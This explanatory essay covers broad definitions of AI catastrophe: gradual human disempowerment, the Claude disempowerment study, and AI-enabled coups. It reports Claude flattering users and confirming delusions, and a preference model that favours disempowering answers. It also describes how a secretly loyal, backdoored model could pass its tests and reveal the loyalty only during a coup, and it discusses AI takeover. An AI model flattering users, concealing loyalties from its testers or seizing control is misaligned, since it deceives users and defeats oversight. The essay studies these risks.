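# AI catastrophes that death counts and "loss of control" leave out

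## Four outcomes and two ways of describing catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will do harm on a larger scale than ordinary accidents and crimes do. Lawmakers, AI companies and expert panels need to define this risk before they can regulate it, test for it or estimate how likely it is. They have mostly defined it in terms of mass death, very large property damage, or humans losing control of an AI system. Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future use a broader definition, under which a population that is alive, healthy and even rich can still suffer a catastrophe if it loses something large enough and cannot get it back.

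*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares two futures and concludes that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential outcome is. In one future, large and healthy populations have permanently lost any influence over where their civilisation is going. In the other, an enormous number of people die but the survivors can still rebuild. Measured by deaths, the second is the worse disaster, although it is the only one from which people can recover. The conclusion is hard to reject for anyone who thinks a say in the future is worth much, but people disagree about how much it is worth.

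### The vocabulary

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. An event that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but can never again decide the direction of their civilisation. They must lose both their influence and every realistic means of recovering it, so Sienicki and Sienicki do not count mere delegation. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule its operations but could go back to a human scheduler next month has not been disempowered in this sense.

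Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar story in which AI systems abruptly seize power. It distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment in the economy. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but gradually lose almost all say in economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper. A society could in principle lose influence gradually and then win it back, but the paper argues that the loss could become effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

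Extreme power concentration here means that a very small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Humans are still in charge, and no AI system has to malfunction for this to happen. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, would, if anything, help the group by making its AI systems more dependable.

A worse-than-extinction outcome is a future with suffering on such a vast scale that non-existence would be preferable. The risk of such an outcome is called an "s-risk", short for "suffering risk". Lock-in is a state of affairs that its victims or their successors can no longer reverse. It distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a terrible decade.

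### Survivable catastrophes in the older definitions

This widening goes back at least to *Existential Risks*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition comes from a grid that classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Death is terminal, but so are a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A worldwide Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would count as endurable in this technical sense because humanity could eventually recover. If the regime were permanent, it would be existential even if it caused no additional deaths.

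Some of Bostrom's examples resemble present worries about AI. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, chooses its goals and founds a stable, repressive world government. In another, evolutionary competition slowly erodes what people value, and may be impossible to stop once it starts. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the extinctions and the survivable outcomes. He also remarks in passing that a world shaped by one selfish mind, copied into a computer and then enhanced, could be "worse than worthless".

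Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later redefined the classes in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive capacity and control over nature as it could ever have. Bostrom observed that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, and argued that the other classes were comparably serious. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, cut the list to three and linked them through the idea that losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures.

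| Scheme | Class | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster |
| | Crunches | Human life goes on but never reaches a more advanced, "posthuman" stage |
| | Shrieks | A posthuman stage arrives, in a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable |
| | Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value |
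| Bostrom, 2013 | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
| | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction | A world without humans |
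| | Unrecoverable collapse | A world without civilisation |
| | Unrecoverable dystopia | Civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value |

Only three of these eleven classes require everyone to die. Ord gave the interviewer Andy Fitch "a world in chains" as an example of the last class, where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives. Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them, as summarised in the entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. None of the inhabitants want an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. A dictatorship is the obvious example of an enforced dystopia. The desired kind poses a particular problem for policy because its inhabitants would have no complaint to bring to a regulator.

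Philosophers wrote these definitions to decide what matters most, and a legislator could not simply copy them into law. Bostrom concedes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas calling a future "dismally" flawed requires a value judgement. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that originates on Earth, not our species in particular. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves allows that an AI takeover followed by human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. On that reading, an event in which living people lost everything, including their influence, might not qualify, though most voters would presumably want a law to protect those people.

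Greaves also gives a reason for including survivable outcomes that does not depend on extinction being very bad. Some people doubt that extinction is very bad because of their views on future generations, suffering, or what humans do to other species. Greaves expects that even they would probably count a permanent totalitarian takeover made possible by technology as a catastrophe.

### Why officials chose deaths, damage and control

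A death-and-damage threshold is a legal or company definition that counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would exceed a set number of casualties or sum of money. The leading example is California's frontier AI law, SB 53. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the state defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a catastrophic risk is a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An earlier draft set the casualty figure at 100, according to another analysis by the same committee.

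There is a good practical case for having some such number. AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they state which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these limits differ so much, and rest so often on private tests, that outsiders can neither compare them nor check whether a model has crossed one. A company with weak limits then puts pressure on the others to match it. A shared minimum with a shared way of measuring would let auditors compare companies now and let an enforcement body act later.

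For misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, Anterola and colleagues build the minimum on expected harm:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm from each success. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success causes $3 million in harm. Expected harm is then $60 million a year, and the AI system's contribution is the part that would not have happened without it. The calculation works only if $h$ has a unit, such as deaths or dollars. Influence over the future has no unit so far. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they call it conceptual shorthand, not a calibrated scale. Anterola and colleagues themselves stop using expected harm for AI that automates AI research, which could worsen power concentration and loss of control without following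 any one path to harm. They track the rate of AI progress instead.

A single scale can combine the two kinds of measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate risks on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as authoritarian lock-in. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A legislator who added lock-in to a casualty threshold would also have to decide how many deaths it should be treated as equivalent to.

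Loss of control usually means that humans are unable to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The phrase had official backing by 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting, named misuse and loss of control as its two priorities. It said the work was urgent because frontier AI was developing quickly and its dangers were new. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing domestic and international processes, saying that they wanted to avoid duplicating work and did not mean to minimise these problems. This was more a way of dividing the work than a theory of catastrophe, and it was sensible if the other processes did take up the rest. After the summit, the UK government reported in the chair's statement that participants had found misuse, loss of control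 and possible leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

Definitions of "loss of control" differ in how severe the outcome must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes one from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The *Playbook* reserves "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, notably extinction, and uses "bounded" for less absolute cases. European legislators use the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

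### Four scenarios and five questions

The four outcomes are imagined cases for testing these wordings, not forecasts. Each is assumed to be permanent, which sets aside the question of what would make it last, the hardest factual one.

1. Takeover with survivors. AI systems acting together seize control of governments, armies and infrastructure, and kill few people in doing so. They keep the population fed, housed and healthy, and no human decision ever again changes what they do.
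2. Slow displacement. Over several decades firms, ministries and media companies replace people with AI, one post at a time, because it is cheaper and better. No incident marks the change. People still vote and shop at the end of it, but neither has much effect, and they cannot undo it.
3. Seizure by a few. A handful of people use AI systems that obey them faithfully to take over a powerful state and then the rest of the world. There are few deaths, since resistance is hopeless, and their rule has no end in sight.
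4. Lasting suffering. Vast numbers of people, or of other beings able to suffer, live in conditions worse than not existing. The arrangement sustains itself indefinitely, whoever or whatever began it.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to see what a narrow definition leaves uncounted. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI, and let $E$ be any of three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Then

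$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

The last term is the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint with no such catastrophe along the way, as in slow displacement. Anyone who drops this term is assuming it is zero. It may be small, but that would need to be argued for.

A text's answers to five questions show how it would treat the four scenarios. The first question is which harms count. Some definitions count only death, injury and property damage, while others add harm to rights or democratic government. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crises along six axes, one of which is whether the harm is tangible or intangible. In the takeover, displacement and seizure scenarios, nearly all of the loss is intangible.

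The California definition refers to harm from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event, so it would never trigger a duty to report incidents.

A definition of catastrophe might require the cause to be an AI system acting on its own, a criminal using an AI tool, or the developer. Slow displacement has no culprit, and in the seizure the AI systems do exactly what their users tell them.

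*Does lawful conduct count?* *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* treats legitimacy (whether someone has the authority to use a capability for a given purpose) separately from intent, and applies both to power concentration. The distinction is useful because a head of government could carry out much of a seizure of power through valid orders, and every step of a displacement could be legal. California's definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

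Bostrom and Ord treat permanence as the defining feature of existential catastrophe, but a threshold of 50 casualties applies whether or not society recovers. None of the six axes for sorting crises concerns reversibility either. This may be partly because permanence is so hard to establish. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. Even then, the observer cannot rule out that the dictatorship will be short-lived. Officials who waited for proof of permanence would therefore wait forever, so a text that used permanence as a criterion would have to refer to the chance of an irreversible loss, judged beforehand on the available evidence.

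## Human disempowerment without mass death

The slow-displacement scenario summarizes an argument that Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 and also made in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. The argument is more about institutions than machines. It does not assume a sudden jump in what AI can do, and it is supposed to hold even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

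### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why most governments, markets and media serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer these institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that people also influence them by being needed, which is easy to overlook because it has always been the case. A factory needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a television channel needs people to make and watch its programmes. An institution that depends on people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

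AI weakens workers' power over the institutions that employ them by doing their work. Suppose an insurance firm replaces its claims staff with software. The obvious loss is their wages, but the staff also lose the ability to refuse an instruction they think is cruel, tell a journalist about it, or go on strike. That matters little in one firm's claims department, but it matters a great deal if an army replaces conscripts, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, with drones that would fire when ordered.

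Competition then keeps the process going. A firm, newspaper or army that insists on human staff costs more to run and works more slowly than its rivals. Societies already accept some disadvantages of this kind, such as slow jury trials and the output lost to weekends, so a lot depends on how large the disadvantage is. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outperform people in most economic, cultural and political work, in which case those who keep humans in charge will eventually lose customers, audiences or wars to those who don't. If the gap stayed at ten or twenty per cent, a rich society could decide to accept it.

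A society whose workers are losing economic power could try to restore it through politics, such as by reserving certain jobs for people, or through culture, if customers came to prefer things made by humans. But firms that profit from replacing workers will have money to lobby against such laws and to shape public opinion, and success at either brings them more money. Losses in the economy, culture and the state therefore make each other harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more aggressively than people do. For example, a media company that earns its money from attention would get better at holding attention whether or not its audience benefited.

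### A state funded by taxes on AI profits

A state that depends on wage taxes needs its people to have jobs, so it funds schools and hospitals and tolerates a good deal of bargaining from the workers it taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

Some invented figures make the change easier to see. Let a state tax wages $W$ and profits $\Pi$ at the same rate of 30%, so that its revenue is

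$$R = 0.3\,W + 0.3\,\Pi$$

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 85.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

Output and the state's income have both tripled. But before automation, a strike by every worker in the country would have cost the treasury at least three-fifths of its revenue. Now, if the AI companies can run without people, it would cost a twentieth.

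The people who run this state can now let the schools decline without losing revenue later. They have to be much more careful with a handful of AI companies, which could move abroad, so they meet with those companies and let them help draft the laws. Citizens still vote, but they get much of their information from AI systems that the companies or the government operate. If they protest, they face a police force and an army that no longer consist of their neighbours. Nobody in this story has broken a law or set out to disempower anyone, and taxing the profits was a sensible way to pay for public services.

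Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil revenue answer less to their citizens, and several oil-rich monarchies fit that description. Norway does not, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. This is some reason to think that strong institutions can survive when the state has little need for its citizens' taxes. But this evidence is limited because Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, offices and army, and in the scenario those needs disappear too.

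### Comfort, destitution and permanence

The state in the example could easily pay all its citizens a generous income, which would leave them disempowered only in relative terms. But with the same figures, they could also become destitute, and so disempowered in absolute terms. The institutions making the payments would get nothing in return, so the payments would depend on habit and goodwill, and AI companies might outbid people for land and energy.

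Kulveit and colleagues call the result existential because they think it would be permanent. People who lose out in ordinary politics can vote, strike, take their business elsewhere or, as a last resort, revolt. By the end of the process, people would be disempowered in the sense that these remedies would no longer work.

The claim that disempowerment would be permanent is the weakest part of the argument. Pensioners do very little paid work, yet they are among the best-protected voters in rich countries, so people can keep influence after institutions stop needing their labour. If most citizens held voting shares in AI companies, they would also have a claim on the profits and some say over the companies, even if nobody needed their work. Neither point is decisive. Pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and small shareholders mostly let fund managers vote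 for them, a job the managers could hand to AI. Still, the argument requires votes and property to stop giving people influence once institutions no longer need people, which is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

### What people would lose

"Disempowerment" covers several losses, and people could suffer one without the others. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three in analysing the more familiar scenario where AI systems actively seize power. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter, friendships and some sense of meaning. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

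In the takeover scenario, the survivors are dominated and disenfranchised but not much incapacitated, since the AI systems feed and house them. Slow displacement may only disenfranchise people if they remain comfortable, but it also incapacitates them if they become destitute. Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence, so a seizure of power by a few people would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, although those few would plainly dominate almost everyone else.

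Bales points out that inferring powerless people from powerful AI conflates two meanings of "power". If someone has illegitimate power over other people, those people are worse off by definition. But someone can gain power to do things without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can also do more than before. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. A further argument is needed to show that this would disempower humans.

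Bales finds two candidates. In one, AI systems seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works only if the systems fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak cannot overpower people, while sufficiently strong ones have nothing to gain from human labour or to fear from human anger. The case is also strongest if force works better than trade, which it may not, because force invites retaliation and people would have other AI systems on their side.

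In the other argument, AI systems take resources that people need, or remake the world in ways that crowd people out. This argument does not depend on a Goldilocks zone, but its extreme version does depend on systems having very broad goals. For a stock-trading system, making as much money as possible, forever and by any means, is a broad goal, while giving good advice about a single trade in the next minute is a narrow one. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

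This scepticism applies less to slow displacement, which Bales deliberately sets aside and which does not rely on the same assumptions. No AI system needs a broad goal of its own, because firms and governments supply the ambition. Peaceful trade makes a violent takeover less likely, but it is how displacement happens. Bales also allows in a note that very many systems with modest goals could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip vegetation.

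Disempowerment may not always be bad. Bales mostly leaves the question open, but describes a case in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. People would have a say in very little of what that wider civilisation did. Bales thinks that whether to call this disempowerment depends partly on whether it is undesirable, which in turn depends on what sort of civilisation the AI systems build. If the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people, their greater influence might even be fair once they existed, though it would not follow that anyone ought to create them.

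The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also accepts that people could plan to hand over the future and have it turn out well, but he thinks this would be "super hard", and that the chances would be especially poor if they lost control by accident. People are most likely to disagree about slow displacement that leaves humans comfortable. Those who care only about how well lives go might prefer it to many futures in which humans stay in charge, and would worry mainly about whether the comfort would last. But anyone who values self-government for its own sake would consider it a disaster even if the comfort lasted.

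### Small harms that end in collapse

This argument is easy to confuse with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, also from 2025. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, summarises that account in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising both arguments. Kasirzadeh contrasts abrupt, "decisive" catastrophes with a build-up of less severe harms that gradually weakens economic and political systems. The scenario is called "Perfect Storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity (digital, biological and epistemic), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, society fails to react as the harms converge, until they set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

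Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in slow displacement they may work better than ever, but for purposes that no longer include people. Someone could report a cyberattack, a fraud or an abusive surveillance programme when it happened, so a good register of AI incidents might reveal a MISTER-like build-up if somebody added up the entries. Most of the steps in slow displacement look like improvements, so the register would stay empty. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario would also probably kill a great many people, so a death-and-damage threshold would eventually apply to it, though too late to be of much use.

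### Whether people would resist

Jedlička thinks both accounts leave out most of what happens when technology upsets a society. They describe plenty of positive feedback, in which one loss makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes people into stopping the process. History has many examples of negative feedback. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than the Luddites did. Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and a screenwriters' strike that demanded rules on the use of AI.

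In the same critique, Jedlička questions whether the outcome would be the same worldwide. The United States, China and the European Union have different institutions and regulate AI differently, so he expects them to adopt it at different speeds and perhaps in different directions. Within each society, people whose income depends on AI might form one political bloc and people who have lost work or autonomy another. The expectation of very powerful AI could then set off a political upheaval before the AI itself arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Predictions of disempowerment might even alarm enough people to prevent it.

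In October 2026, CBS News introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". As the headline suggests, the idea was still little known.

Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people would need politics and culture to protect their place in the economy, while the economy was putting pressure on both. AI would also give states unprecedented influence over what people think and do, making coordination harder. Jedlička acknowledges that they also discuss revolution, though only in passing, and expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold it off.

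Jedlička is surely right that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but that doesn't mean resistance would stop it. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes and tax revolts work because they deprive employers of output and treasuries of revenue. AI removes that leverage, so resistance would have to come early, while institutions still needed the people who were resisting.

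Whether people can change course depends mainly on timing. If millions lose jobs or status within a few years, while human workers are still necessary for most production, they will have both the motive and the means to do so. If displacement is slow and well compensated, they may not want to change course until they no longer can. Jedlička also accepts that the gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the order it had attacked. Different regional paths help only if the regions that opt out can withstand competition from the others, which again depends on how large the penalty for opting out is.

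### Whether loyal AI would help

A more technical objection is that AI itself could protect people. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that corrigible AI would address the problem fairly directly. The commenter meant AI that works as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, rather than carrying the user around. A citizen with such an AI could understand a tax reform as well as any lobbyist and see where it was leading. The commenter admitted that corrigibility was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

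David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the original paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, civilisational forces could still push humanity towards losing control of the future. Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That is one person's judgement, and it is much higher than the argument alone would justify, because many of the argument's steps remain untested.

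Suppose a shopkeeper asks a loyal, honest AI adviser whether to replace the staff. The adviser recommends it, because the shop across the road has already done so and will soon undercut everyone else. It may add that the town would be better off if no shop did this. The shopkeeper now understands the problem but cannot solve it without an agreement that binds all the shopkeepers. AI could also help draft and enforce such agreements by checking that people keep them, and this seems the more promising form of the objection. But the people with the most to lose from an agreement would have advisers too, and probably more of them.

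People also might not notice their disempowerment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems degrades the skills people need to oversee them. They also complain that developers tell users to check an AI agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation rather than a new experiment, and they think better design could counteract the loss of skill.

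### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to measure disempowerment in ordinary AI use. Sharma and McCain wrote it at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Their co-authors included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who helped make the original argument.

A person suffers what some researchers call situational disempowerment to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone might use an AI assistant while deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant could falsely persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest that matters to them, or draft a public comment for them that does not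 express what they think.

Because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as whether Claude had confirmed a user's delusion or the user had left a moral decision to it. They looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a loose test because the scale has only four levels. Haiku wrongly discarded just over 10% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs.

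| What the classifiers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
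| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues note that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Flattering agreement was the most common cause, and fabrication was uncommon. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others it wrote users' entire exchanges with a romantic partner, which they appeared to send word for word.

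Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were above average even when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when users had acted against their own values. People seem to notice a message they regret much more readily than a belief they should not hold, which makes it risky to rely on them to notice a slow change in society. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

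These ratings could also influence later models. Developers have often used people's preferences to train a preference model, which then scores an AI system's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. It sometimes scored the disempowering answers higher, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

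In conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The users who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause, and it does not measure a decline in human autonomy. The short description of Anthropic's web page on the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), presents the study as showing how often AI "undermines users' autonomous judgment", although most of the figures are for potential.

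Individual conversations show little directly about a whole civilisation, because the study's definition of empowerment leaves out influence over the world, which is the subject of the larger argument. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, even if their actions have no effect. A worker who had lost all economic influence, understood exactly why, and voted sincerely against it would count as fully empowered. The study also treats each conversation in isolation, so it cannot track changes in a person over a month or in a country over a decade.

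Neither the low figure for software development nor the high figure for relationships is a good guide to how worried to be. Sharma and colleagues counted delegation only when it involved someone's values or significant personal decisions. A company that handed all its programming to Claude would hardly show up in their data, even though the larger argument starts from that kind of replacement.

The study does bear on one early mechanism. Sharma and colleagues expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before AI working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects the assistant's leanings more than the values of the humans in them, then culture and the economy could drift even while people still held every post. In the conversations studied, some people do hand over personal judgements, and they often like the result. We would need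 different data to tell whether this happens in offices and ministries, and whether the effects add up.

Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Obvious starting points would be the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages. These would not be enough, because both could fall while voters kept control. A better test would be whether government policy still follows public opinion in the countries and industries where automation has gone furthest. If it did even after most people's work no longer brought in much tax revenue, that would be strong evidence against their argument.

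## Seizure of power by people whose AI obeys them

Unlike slow displacement, a seizure of power needs someone who wants it, but obedient AI could greatly reduce the number of other people who have to go along. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025. They worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a coup leader now needs, that it could be secretly loyal to a few people, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems.

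### What a coup leader needs from other people

An ordinary coup needs people to drive the tanks, hold the television station and staff the ministries. In August 1991, the plotters who had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal is usually less dramatic, as when an official stalls or talks to a journalist. Many would-be dictators presumably never try because they expect people to refuse.

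Hadshar's later profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such large undertakings have to convince all these people that the work is at least acceptable, a step that leaders with an AI workforce could skip.

A government could make such a seizure of power possible without meaning to. Armies already answer to a head of state or government, so a ministry buying autonomous weapons might ask the supplier to make them obey that person. But human soldiers are also supposed to refuse plainly illegal orders. If the supplier copied the chain of command and left out the duty to refuse, the weapons would fire on parliament when ordered to. Even a small force of them might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country after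 persuading other units not to intervene. But mature democracies have almost never had coups, and troops who would stand aside for a general they knew might not do so for drones.

An AI with a secret loyalty serves someone else while its victims believe it is working for them. For example, someone at an AI company could alter a model's training so that it does its job properly, passes its tests, and favours that person whenever it can do so unnoticed. If the company uses this model to help train the next one, the model can pass the loyalty on. A few generations later, a defence ministry could buy a model that has inherited the loyalty and put it in charge of weapons. The ministry's testers would find nothing wrong, because the system would reveal its loyalty only in a real coup, which they cannot stage convincingly.

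80,000 Hours says secret loyalties may become possible as AI advances. For now, anyone building a secret loyalty into an AI would have to hide it from colleagues who can read the training code and logs. That protection weakens as AI does more of the engineering, because there are fewer colleagues to fool and the AI systems that review the code might share the loyalty.

Exclusive access could make both of these methods easier, or even unnecessary. AI companies already use some models they have not released. The gap between insiders and everyone else could become enormous in an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. A company that started this loop a few months ahead of its rivals might finish far ahead. It could then hack many military AI systems at once, or build up weapons in secret while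 its AI planned better than any military's staff. 80,000 Hours concedes that the last possibility sounds like science fiction. Whether it could happen depends on how strong the feedback is, which nobody knows.

A few companies already dominate AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These three are under the same government, and a government with authority over a handful of companies could take control of most of the world's AI. The figures don't mean that anyone is close to ruling the world, because the three cloud companies are rivals and Nvidia has little say over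 a chip once it has sold it.

### Why solving alignment would not help

In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned AI takes only actions its operator would approve of, while a value-aligned AI follows some impersonal system of values. If the operator wants a coup, an intent-aligned AI will carry it out, and better alignment makes the AI less likely to fail halfway. In Borretti's account, what happens after such a system takes over the world depends on the operator's character.

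Alignment problems may protect people from coups. 80,000 Hours points out that those who want power would be less willing to use AI to seize it if the AI might turn on them. Reliable alignment removes that worry. This is a poor reason to leave alignment unsolved, because a reckless plotter might go ahead anyway. Someone who runs a coup with AI has to give it control of weapons and communications, and has few people to spare for checking on it. A misaligned AI would then have an unusually good opportunity to keep what it had seized.

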